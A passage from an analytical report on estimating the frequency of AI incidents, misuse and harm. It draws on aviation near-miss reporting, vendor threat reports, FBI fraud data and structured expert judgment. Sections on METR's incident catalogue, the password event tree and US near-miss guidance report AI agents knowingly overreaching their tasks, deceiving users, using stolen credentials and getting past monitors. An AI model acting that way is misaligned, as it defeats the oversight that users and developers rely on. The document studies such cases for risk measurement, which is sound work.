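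### What pilots' confidential reports can show

Near-miss reporting is most developed in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, they do so partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, will not fine or suspend a pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it. To qualify, the pilot must report within ten days, and the FAA must have found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. NASA also removes the names and eventually destroys the original report.

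The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase that does not reflect an equal increase in the danger of flying. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft. The FAA warns that not everyone knows of the system or is equally motivated to use it, and that reports cover only some of the similar events that occur. It therefore advises against using the data to determine distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for finding hazards and accident precursors.

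NASA does claim one statistical use for the database, which is to give "definitive lower-bound estimates" of how often events happen (quoted in doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). From 1988 to 1994, the system received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude. If NASA correctly merged reports about the same event, an average of at least 4,900 overshoots happened per year, but the reports provide no upper limit. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so even the lower limit relies on what the reporters said.

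A confidential system can be excellent for learning because one good report may be enough to prompt a fix, even if nobody knows how often the problem occurs. After one NASA alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that crews survive incidents and can explain what they did, while a crew member who survives an accident may have strong reasons not to admit an error.

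Some of the features that encourage candid reports make the counts less reliable. Immunity gives a pilot who broke a rule more reason to report than one who noticed a hazard, so some kinds of event are more likely to be reported than others. NASA destroys the original reports, so nobody can reclassify them under a new definition, as the Shell team did with offshore leaks. NASA's analysts also choose which reports to study in detail, and less than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Reports of actual accidents go to a different agency, so the database leaves out near misses that became accidents and cannot supply the second factor either.

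Estimating rates requires a sample that does not depend on who decides to report. NASA tried to get one through a telephone survey of pilots, which the National Academies reviewed in *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). Interviewers asked each pilot how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period, usually 60 days, and how many safety events they had seen, so the survey collected both exposure and event counts. But good sampling could not make up for badly defined events. The questions combined very different parts of the industry, some were ambiguous, and others asked for details that pilots could hardly have known. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported the reviewers' conclusion that the results should not be used to measure rates or trends.

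AI developers could sample more easily than NASA because they can draw agent runs at random from their logs. If reviewers read 10,000 runs and found 12 near misses, the estimated rate would be 1.2 per 1,000 runs, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.1. The interval would be valid only if the reviewers recognised near misses reliably and the logs were complete.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

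METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, contained 44 incidents in mid-2026, before the Hugging Face breach in July and Anthropic's disclosure in October of its model's visa applications. A language model scores each incident on two scales. The overreach score measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and the deception score measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

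The catalogue cannot show how often precursors occur, because METR chose the incidents for their interest and does not divide their number by exposure. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations, but the catalogue includes only 18 incidents from them. Another 24 came from public documents and two from companies that wished to remain anonymous. Thirteen of the public cases concern Claude Mythos Preview and one concerns Opus 4.6, but the difference may reflect only how much Anthropic published about each model. METR could calculate a rate of cheating in its own evaluations, because it knows how many evaluations it ran.

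The scores are more relevant to the second factor because they show how far each agent got toward an accident. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

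The rule of three cannot be used here to show that fewer than 7% of such agents defeat monitoring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The tiers are also not probabilities, so to use the scores in the precursor equation, an analyst would need to estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail for each tier.

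### Near misses in US guidance and GovAI's proposal

The October 2026 guidance from three US agencies that defines control incidents also defines a control near miss, which Hoefer describes as an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The definition could help supply the first factor by specifying what developers should count. But to decide whether an event counts, a developer must already judge the second factor, how likely an incident was. The NRC makes the same decision with a calculated probability and a numerical threshold. Without these, developers' counts of near misses will be as hard to compare as their counts of control incidents.

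A control incident need not harm anyone, so the path from a near miss to harm has two steps:

frequency of harm = near-miss frequency × P(incident after a near miss) × P(harm after an incident).

Under the guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse root causes. This information could help estimate both probabilities. The agencies have also created channels for sharing reports of near misses, but participation is voluntary. Companies may hesitate to describe failures in detail when those descriptions could later be used against them in court.

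GovAI proposes making near-miss reporting mandatory, which would supply more of the numerator of the first factor if developers notice the events. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and according to Hoefer the company didn't detect it until late September. Events with no outside victim would be even harder to notice.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious near misses and rules on which data developers must preserve, both of which would help with the second factor. It further recommends a trial of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, much as the FAA protects pilots. This protection would probably raise the reporting probability. The brief's seven recommendations don't include reporting exposure, which is also needed to calculate a frequency.

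### What could replace the plant model

For AI, an event tree of safeguards could take the place of the plant model. In the password example, an analyst might estimate four probabilities:

- The agent uses the password: 20%, from repeated simulations of the same situation.
- The monitor fails to stop it: 10%, from tests with staged misbehaviour.
- The password opens a critical system: 10%, from a review of the company's accounts.
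- The company cannot undo the damage in time: 50%, from expert judgment.

Multiplying them gives 0.001, the second factor assumed at the start. To build such a tree for a real event, the analyst needs to know what the agent saw, did and could access. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as the necessary records. They note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

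The multiplication is less reliable for an agent than for a reactor because an agent, unlike a broken pump, may try a different route when it meets an obstacle, and the tree must include that route too. The steps also may not be independent, since agents that are willing to use a stolen password may be better at hiding it. If the monitor misses half of those agents instead of a tenth, the result is 0.005, five times the first answer. The developer would also have to re-estimate the first two probabilities for each new model.

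A log of near misses can at least correct the estimates for the early steps in the tree. Minarick and Kukielka compared failure probabilities from their reactor reports with those in the NRC's 1975 risk study and found that many agreed within a factor of ten. A developer could check its simulations the same way. If there are 20 stolen passwords a year and the simulations put the chance that the agent uses each one at 20%, the log should contain about four uses a year. If it contains 12, the simulated figure is probably too low. The later steps are harder to check because few events get that far.

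## Misuse reports and attackers who adapt

Misuse differs from most accidents because someone wants the safeguards to fail. Much of the public evidence about people who misuse models comes from the companies that provide them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about the accounts they have banned and the operations they have disrupted.

### What the threat reports count

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns. In the first, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. In the second, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

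An analyst could count two operations, seven false identities or almost 100 articles, and each count would give a different rate. Analysts could also disagree about how far these were AI events, because the centre's employees produced much of its material themselves, and OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

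OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6 and has rated few above 2. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), it rated a Russian campaign 5 and an Iranian campaign 4, the first two it has reported as high-impact. Two such campaigns in two and a half years of reports is a rate of 0.8 a year (95% interval 0.1 to 2.9). The interval accounts for chance variation, but not for campaigns that OpenAI missed or that used other companies' models.

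The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. That selection suits a report meant to help others recognise new threats, but it makes the number of cases depend on what the editors found interesting. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned more accounts, but selected those with enough detail to show the attackers' techniques.

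OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven case studies and often refers to "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts instead of giving a number. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a different population, drawing on activity in Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. One of its main cases is an attack tool that criminals probably built with another company's model. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

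These threat reports usually give neither a total nor an exposure. Some totals are available elsewhere, such as the banned-account figures used in the insurers' incident index. Anthropic also publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act that cover its enforcement actions on some features of Claude.ai. Dividing all bans by all active accounts would give a rate of bans rather than a rate of misuse.

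### How enforcement changes the count

The number of bans depends on how many people misuse a model, but also on two things that don't measure misuse: how many of those people the company catches and how many accounts each of them opens.

Catching attackers depends partly on luck and on other companies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts linked to a Chinese influence operation after a lead from Meta. Without that lead, OpenAI's count might have been one operation lower.

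Better enforcement can increase the number of bans per attacker. Google found that attackers use automated systems to register accounts and rotate through them. Suppose an attacker opens a new account whenever the old one is banned. If the company takes a month to find each account, it bans this attacker 12 times a year, but if it takes a week, the number rises to 52. Attackers can also avoid opening accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

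News-based databases are not an independent check on companies' misuse reports, because they pick up the companies' own announcements. For example, the OECD's incident monitor includes the entry *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) because OpenAI disclosed the ban.

These records don't cover models that people run on their own machines, because no provider sees the prompts. OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose colleagues ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. OpenAI learned of this only because the user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on the work.

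### Displacement

Inspecting one pipe doesn't change how fast the pipe next to it corrodes, but an attacker who meets a good safeguard can switch to a provider with a weaker one. Criminologists call this displacement.

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's record would show a successful refusal, even though the misuse still happened.

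The campaign had little effect. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each by late November. The operators might have had a better plan without the refusal, but OpenAI's other evidence suggests that distribution matters more than AI-written text. In a Russian case, one prompt produced a batch of tweets. The most-read tweet had over 150,000 views and was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-read had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers.

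A hypothetical example shows how displacement affects the counts. Criminals run 1,000 fraud campaigns a year with AI, and two providers each detect 20% of the campaigns that use their models. Provider A then introduces a safeguard that drives away 400 campaigns, of which 100 move to provider B and 300 to downloadable models.

| Where the campaigns get their AI | Campaigns before | Detected before | Campaigns after | Detected after |
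|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 600 | 120 | 200 | 40 |
| Provider B | 300 | 60 | 400 | 80 |
| Downloadable models | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 120 |

Provider A can truthfully report that detected misuse fell by two thirds, and the two companies together can report a fall of one third, although the number of fraud campaigns has not changed.

Displacement is rarely this complete, since some attackers give up and others use weaker tools. If a safeguard drives away n campaigns and a share d of them continue elsewhere, the total number of campaigns falls by n(1 − d). In the example, d is 1. If it were 0.5, the safeguard would prevent 200 campaigns, but provider A's count would still fall from 120 to 40. Provider A therefore cannot estimate d from its own logs, and without d it cannot tell how much harm the safeguard prevented.

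Averages can also mislead when attackers adapt. Suppose three equally useful models refuse 99%, 99% and 50% of harmful requests. Someone who picks one at random succeeds 17% of the time, while someone who tries all three succeeds about 51% of the time if the refusals are independent. If assessors averaged over the three models as they do over pressure vessels, the resulting generic frequency would be too low by a factor of three for an attacker who tries them all.

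Some attackers have automated their response to defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that a Russian influence operation returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models. A frequency measured before a new defence may therefore be out of date as soon as attackers find a way around it.

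### The deepfake study

Alongside their work on driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues tried to track deepfake misuse across all providers. They analysed 296 AIID incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers needed a substitute measure of exposure.

They chose stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark. They added up the stars of eight major deepfake projects and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months, as older tools fall out of use. To adjust for media attention, they used Google's index of searches for "deepfake". The model was

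log(expected incidents) = log(star index) + a + b × search interest,

where a and b are numbers estimated from the data. A month with more incidents than the model expects has a positive remainder, which Abraham and colleagues treat as a signal of excess risk. An algorithm then searched for dates when the average remainder changed.

The last such date was March 2022. For the next 43 months the signal stayed above its long-run average, by 0.43 standard deviations, and did not return to its earlier level. The number of incidents stayed close to zero throughout 2022 and did not surge until 2023. The signal still divided into a quiet period and a persistently higher one after changes to the half-life of the stars and to several other settings.

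This is reasonable evidence that recorded deepfake incidents moved to a higher level relative to stars and searches. It does not establish that the average deepfake became more harmful, or that users made more of them on average. Abraham and colleagues say their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

The two adjustments can create or hide a change in the incident rate. If nobody added new stars for a year, the star index would fall by 29%, and a constant number of incidents would look like a 41% rise in the rate. A real increase in deepfakes would lead more people to search for the word, so adjusting for searches could hide part of the increase.

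Star counts also omit commercial products. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. At that rate, Grok would produce 296 images, the number of incidents in the whole study, in less than three minutes. None of that use would appear in the star counts of the eight projects.

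The cause of the break is uncertain too. Abraham and colleagues link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023, a year after the break. They also found that the signal fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but that later international agreements and laws did not reduce it. They argue that a platform can block content at a single point, while nobody can recall software that thousands of people have copied. This is consistent with displacement, although the fall in 2020 is based on very few incidents.

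### Fraud complaints as a better record

In early 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Journalists evidently want a figure for AI-enabled fraud, and there are better sources for it than news databases.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from victims. Its report for 2025 is the first to count complaints that refer to AI separately. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lists 22,364 of these, with reported losses of $893 million. PPC Land puts the totals for all complaints at 1,008,597 and $20.877 billion, so those that refer to AI made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of reported losses.

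These figures can supply a rate. If all the complaints came from the roughly 340 million residents of the United States, there were 6.6 AI-related complaints per 100,000 people in 2025. With more than 22,000 complaints, the uncertainty from chance is only about 1.3% in either direction. Victims complain whichever model the criminals used, so frauds are still recorded when criminals switch from ChatGPT to a downloaded model. In the hypothetical example above, a record of victims would have shown that the total stayed at 1,000.

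The FBI's count of AI-assisted fraud may be wrong because victims don't always know whether criminals used AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI acknowledges that the true number could be higher. For example, in a fake law firm scam described in OpenAI's February report, the criminals mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, which a victim would have no reason to notice. But someone who lost money on a fraudulent "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the criminals never used it, which could inflate the count. The count is therefore probably too low, but it is not a strict lower limit.

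The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference may come from the type of fraud, because investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses but only about 41% of all losses. The higher average therefore does not show that AI makes a given scam more profitable.

Investigators could measure how many AI-enabled cases the complaints miss. The FBI has issued a public alert about the fake law firms, and OpenAI knows that the operation used ChatGPT. If 200 victims of these firms complained and 10 mentioned AI, complaints would reveal 5% of the AI-enabled cases in this scam. As with drug reactions, the share would vary with the type of AI use, since a badly cloned voice is easier to notice than a good translation.

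Victim surveys could include people who never complain. Surveying a random sample also gives a known denominator, but respondents are no better than complainants at recognising AI. Social networks and payment companies can calculate what share of advertisements or transfers are fraudulent, but they often do not know which tool the criminals used. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer.

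The FBI has no AI figure for earlier years, so the series cannot yet show a trend. Part of any increase in the next figure may come from victims who have learned to mention AI. Total complaints rose by 17% from 2024 to 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. A total produced by many independent criminals can change this gradually even while each of them adapts. Last year's fraud rate is therefore a usable starting point for estimating next year's. By contrast, one government's decision could double the yearly count of high-impact influence campaigns.

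## Combining sparse records with expert judgment

Fraud complaints are numerous enough to estimate a rate, but two high-impact influence campaigns are too few, and no record contains an AI-assisted pandemic. An assessor who needs a frequency for such rare events has to ask experts. Nobody had tested the experts behind the Dutch vessel frequencies or labelled their answers as judgments, but analysts can now do both.

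### How the classical model scores experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing experts and weighting their answers. Its name, the classical model, refers to classical hypothesis tests, which supply part of the scoring. The method depends on seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows, or will soon learn, and the experts do not. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, set out the steps:

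1. Each expert answers every question with three values. The expert gives the true answer a 5% chance of lying below the low value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle value and a 95% chance of lying below the high value.
2. The three values divide the possible range into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them in the long run. The analyst counts where the answers to the seed questions actually fell.
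3. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. A score near zero means that the expert's probabilities are probably wrong.
4. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined answer the best score.
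6. For the questions that matter, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

With N seed questions, a share sᵢ of the answers in interval i and an expected share pᵢ, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

and looks up the probability of a value at least that large in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that interval i covers.

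In the following invented example, three experts estimate the same ten leak rates, each of which could plausibly lie anywhere within a range of five powers of ten. For every rate, all three put their middle value at the centre of that range on a logarithmic scale. They differ only in how far apart they put their low and high values.

| Expert | High value ÷ low value | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
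|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 95.1% |
| B | 10,000 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 4.2% |
| C | 3.2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.7% |

For expert A, the calibration formula gives 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)] = 0.89, and the probability of a value at least that large is 0.83. Expert C was much too confident, because six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

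Suppose the three experts then estimate an unknown leak rate in the same way, and an assessor wants the probability that it exceeds ten times the middle value. Expert A's answer implies 5%, B's 27.5% and C's 3.3%. Equal weights give a combined 12%, and the weights in the table give 6%.

### How well the weighted answers perform

Cooke and Goossens collected data from 45 expert panels, with 521 experts and more than 67,000 answers, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. In one panel, ten experts estimated flange leaks after answering eight seed questions. The weighted combination of their estimates had a calibration score of 0.66 and an information score of 1.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.81 for equal weights.

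The weighted answer scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 of the 45 panels. In another 15, the method gave all the weight to one expert. The best expert beat the weighted answer in two panels, and equal weights won in one.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison favours the classical model by scoring the combined answers with the model's own formula, on the same seed questions that determined the weights. Cooke and Goossens had acknowledged that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up.

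A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the result. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) ran this test on 33 later studies. When scored on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to score the result, it beat equal weighting in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 0.1%.

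The weighted answers' advantage comes from their narrower ranges, but they were less well calibrated than the equal-weight answers on the held-out questions. A risk assessor who worries about false precision could reasonably prefer equal weights, and Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to them if the resulting calibration is acceptable.

The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular weights. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate.

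### Ale's objections

Ben Ale, who traced the history of the Dutch vessel frequencies, raises two objections to the classical model in *The case of 10-6 and other alternative opinions*. The first is that its results depend entirely on the seed questions. In one project, analysts used such questions to find out whether firefighters, mathematics students or other students knew most about firefighting, and the other students scored highest. Ale concludes that seed questions must be relevant to the field and that their answers must not be public knowledge.

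Cooke and Goossens agree about relevance and describe a panel of their own, on space debris, in which the seed questions failed. The experts had to estimate the number of new debris particles in each year from 1961 to 1986. They did not know the figures for individual years and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated, so the scores revealed little about their expertise. Even relevant questions can have too much influence. In a panel on office rents, eight of the 16 seed questions were each influential enough that removing just that one changed the combined answer about as much as the experts differed from one another.

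Most panels also have too few questions to separate good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 takes 1,546 judgments. Many of the 45 panels used about ten questions. Related questions make the problem worse, because one unusual event can push many answers in the same direction. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

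Ale's second objection is that experts who know the scoring system can widen their ranges to make sure they contain the true answer. Expert B in the example did this and received 4.2% of the weight. B lost most of the information score because the ranges were wide, and calibration also suffered because about one answer in ten should fall outside them. If B continued this way for 30 questions, the calibration score would fall from 0.55 to 0.10. Cooke has proved that, with many questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe. This answers the strong form of the objection, but it does not rule out a small gain from widening when there are only ten questions.

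Ale nevertheless supports organised elicitation. He adds that asking the one real expert is sometimes better, if anyone can find that person. In 15 panels, the classical model gave one expert all the weight, which is in effect the same as asking only that expert.

Seed questions for AI panels could come from unpublished results. Before publishing a test result, for example, a developer could ask outside experts how often the model left its sandbox. Fraud specialists could have estimated the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints before its release. Some subjects have no comparable results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity panels can draw on decades of incident data, whereas panels on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have not occurred. If no suitable seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to aim for something more modest,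 such as describing the range of expert opinion.

### Estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed elicited models of AI risk concern cyberattacks and come from the research organisation SaferAI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of a single step, in which a criminal group creates malware to attack a large company. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then described five increasingly difficult hacking exercises from a test called Cybench and asked, for each one, how likely the group was to succeed if that exercise were the hardest its AI could reliably solve.

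Twenty experts received invitations and seven stayed to the end of the two-hour workshop. The researchers later excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups, and the table shows their final answers for four of the exercises.

| Time the fastest human team needed for the exercise | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
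| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

The groups had the same information but interpreted it differently. Group A thought that an AI able to solve such hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that tidy exercises reveal little about real malware development, which involves many connected problems. Almost nobody gave an answer close to the 58% average for the hardest exercise, so publishing only that average would hide the disagreement. The disagreement is the pilot's most useful finding because a controlled trial could help to settle it. The 25% starting point was also a judgment, made by professional forecasters in another study, so no number in the pilot came from a count of attacks.

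Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each one they calculated

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product, with one factor for each step. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because a single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given descriptions of five invented cybersecurity professionals.

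The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% too low, the estimate of yearly damage would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual results, the humans estimated more added risk than the simulated experts did, by a factor of more than ten in the largest case.

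*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses incident records only for the baseline without AI. The baseline data came from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert noticed planted errors. The baseline data also omit many attacks, because victims often keep quiet and attackers rarely reveal their failures.

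AI incident records supplied none of the inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes them as too scarce for quantitative analysis and notes that they may not be informative about new models. In a later discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team says that it is working on adding incident trackers and that its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation. A critic in that discussion suspects that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than modelling the steps leading to it.

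The method also weights all experts equally and does not score them on seed questions, so the validation of the classical model does not apply to it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help rank risks. Even the direction of some results is doubtful. In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

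Simulated experts could be easier to test with seed questions than human ones, because a language model can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a group of language models and found the clearest benefit when some models were unreliable. Ale's condition that the answers must not be public is harder to meet for models trained on much of the internet.

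Asking more experts does not replace testing their estimates against known outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various levels of harm were over five years. A panel that large can show what experts think on average, but not whether they are right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

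Some forecasts can soon be compared with outcomes. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the probability that a self-spreading program would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available. One year's outcome can't show whether the probability was right, but many forecasts of this kind could serve as seed questions for later panels.

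### Declaring a phase instead of a rate

Abraham and colleagues found that the AIID tracks California's collision reports poorly. They propose that expert panels declare which phase a type of incident is in, as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than try to estimate exact rates from data like the AIID's.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident, though some may have happened |
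| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very infrequent relative to use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents stay at a high level relative to use |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and mild |

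Knowing a harm's phase can help a regulator decide what to do next. The regulator could begin monitoring when the harm first appears, require incident reports and audits when it spreads, and check whether controls work once it is endemic. These decisions often cannot wait for a reliable rate, and an expert panel can use knowledge that a database lacks, such as which company has just entered a market.

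However, most of the definitions compare incidents with use, so they depend on the same missing exposure data. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a phase requires, in principle, an incident rate. Their definition of rapid expansion excludes growth that merely keeps pace with driving. Yet their rules placed driverless cars in that phase in February 2025, which they attributed to companies putting more cars on the road.

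Judgment can also change the phase without any change in the data. For deepfakes, the full set of rules gave "endemic, mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic, unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. Their reason is sensible, though the two labels would suggest opposite conclusions about whether current controls are enough.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal with an independent panel. Abraham and colleagues interpreted the driverless-car data themselves, after analysing the official collision reports. A better test would give outside experts only the news reports, ask them to declare a phase for each year, and score their answers against the official record. The driverless-car case would then serve as a seed question for panels on harms that have no such record.

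Without a numerical rate, an assessor cannot multiply frequency by harm, compare the result with a legal limit or set an insurance premium. "Endemic" could describe ten deaths a year or ten thousand. A safeguard that halves the rate may leave the phase unchanged, so a regulator could not tell from the phase whether the safeguard was worth the cost. Panels could avoid some of these problems by declaring both a phase and a range for the rate, even if the range covers several powers of ten.

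### Labels for a published frequency

A number based on judgment can look like a measurement once someone copies it out of its original context and into, say, a table of AI failure rates. Srivastava and Sah analyse the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They assume that a failure had a 0.9 chance of causing harm and that the firm could have lost at most about $500 million, and conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98 per software deployment. With a maximum loss of $1 billion, the same calculation would give 0.49. Neither figure is a failure frequency, because we can't tell from one known failure how many deployments went well.

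Readers could recognise such a number if it carried six labels. The table applies them to the invented company whose agents obtain 20 forbidden passwords a year, with an estimated 0.02 cases of serious damage a year.

| Label | What it should state | Entry for the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced each input, and how | Company logs for the 20 passwords; simulations, staged tests and an account review for three probabilities; one expert for the fourth |
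| Date | The period of the record and the model versions | January to December 2026, one model version |
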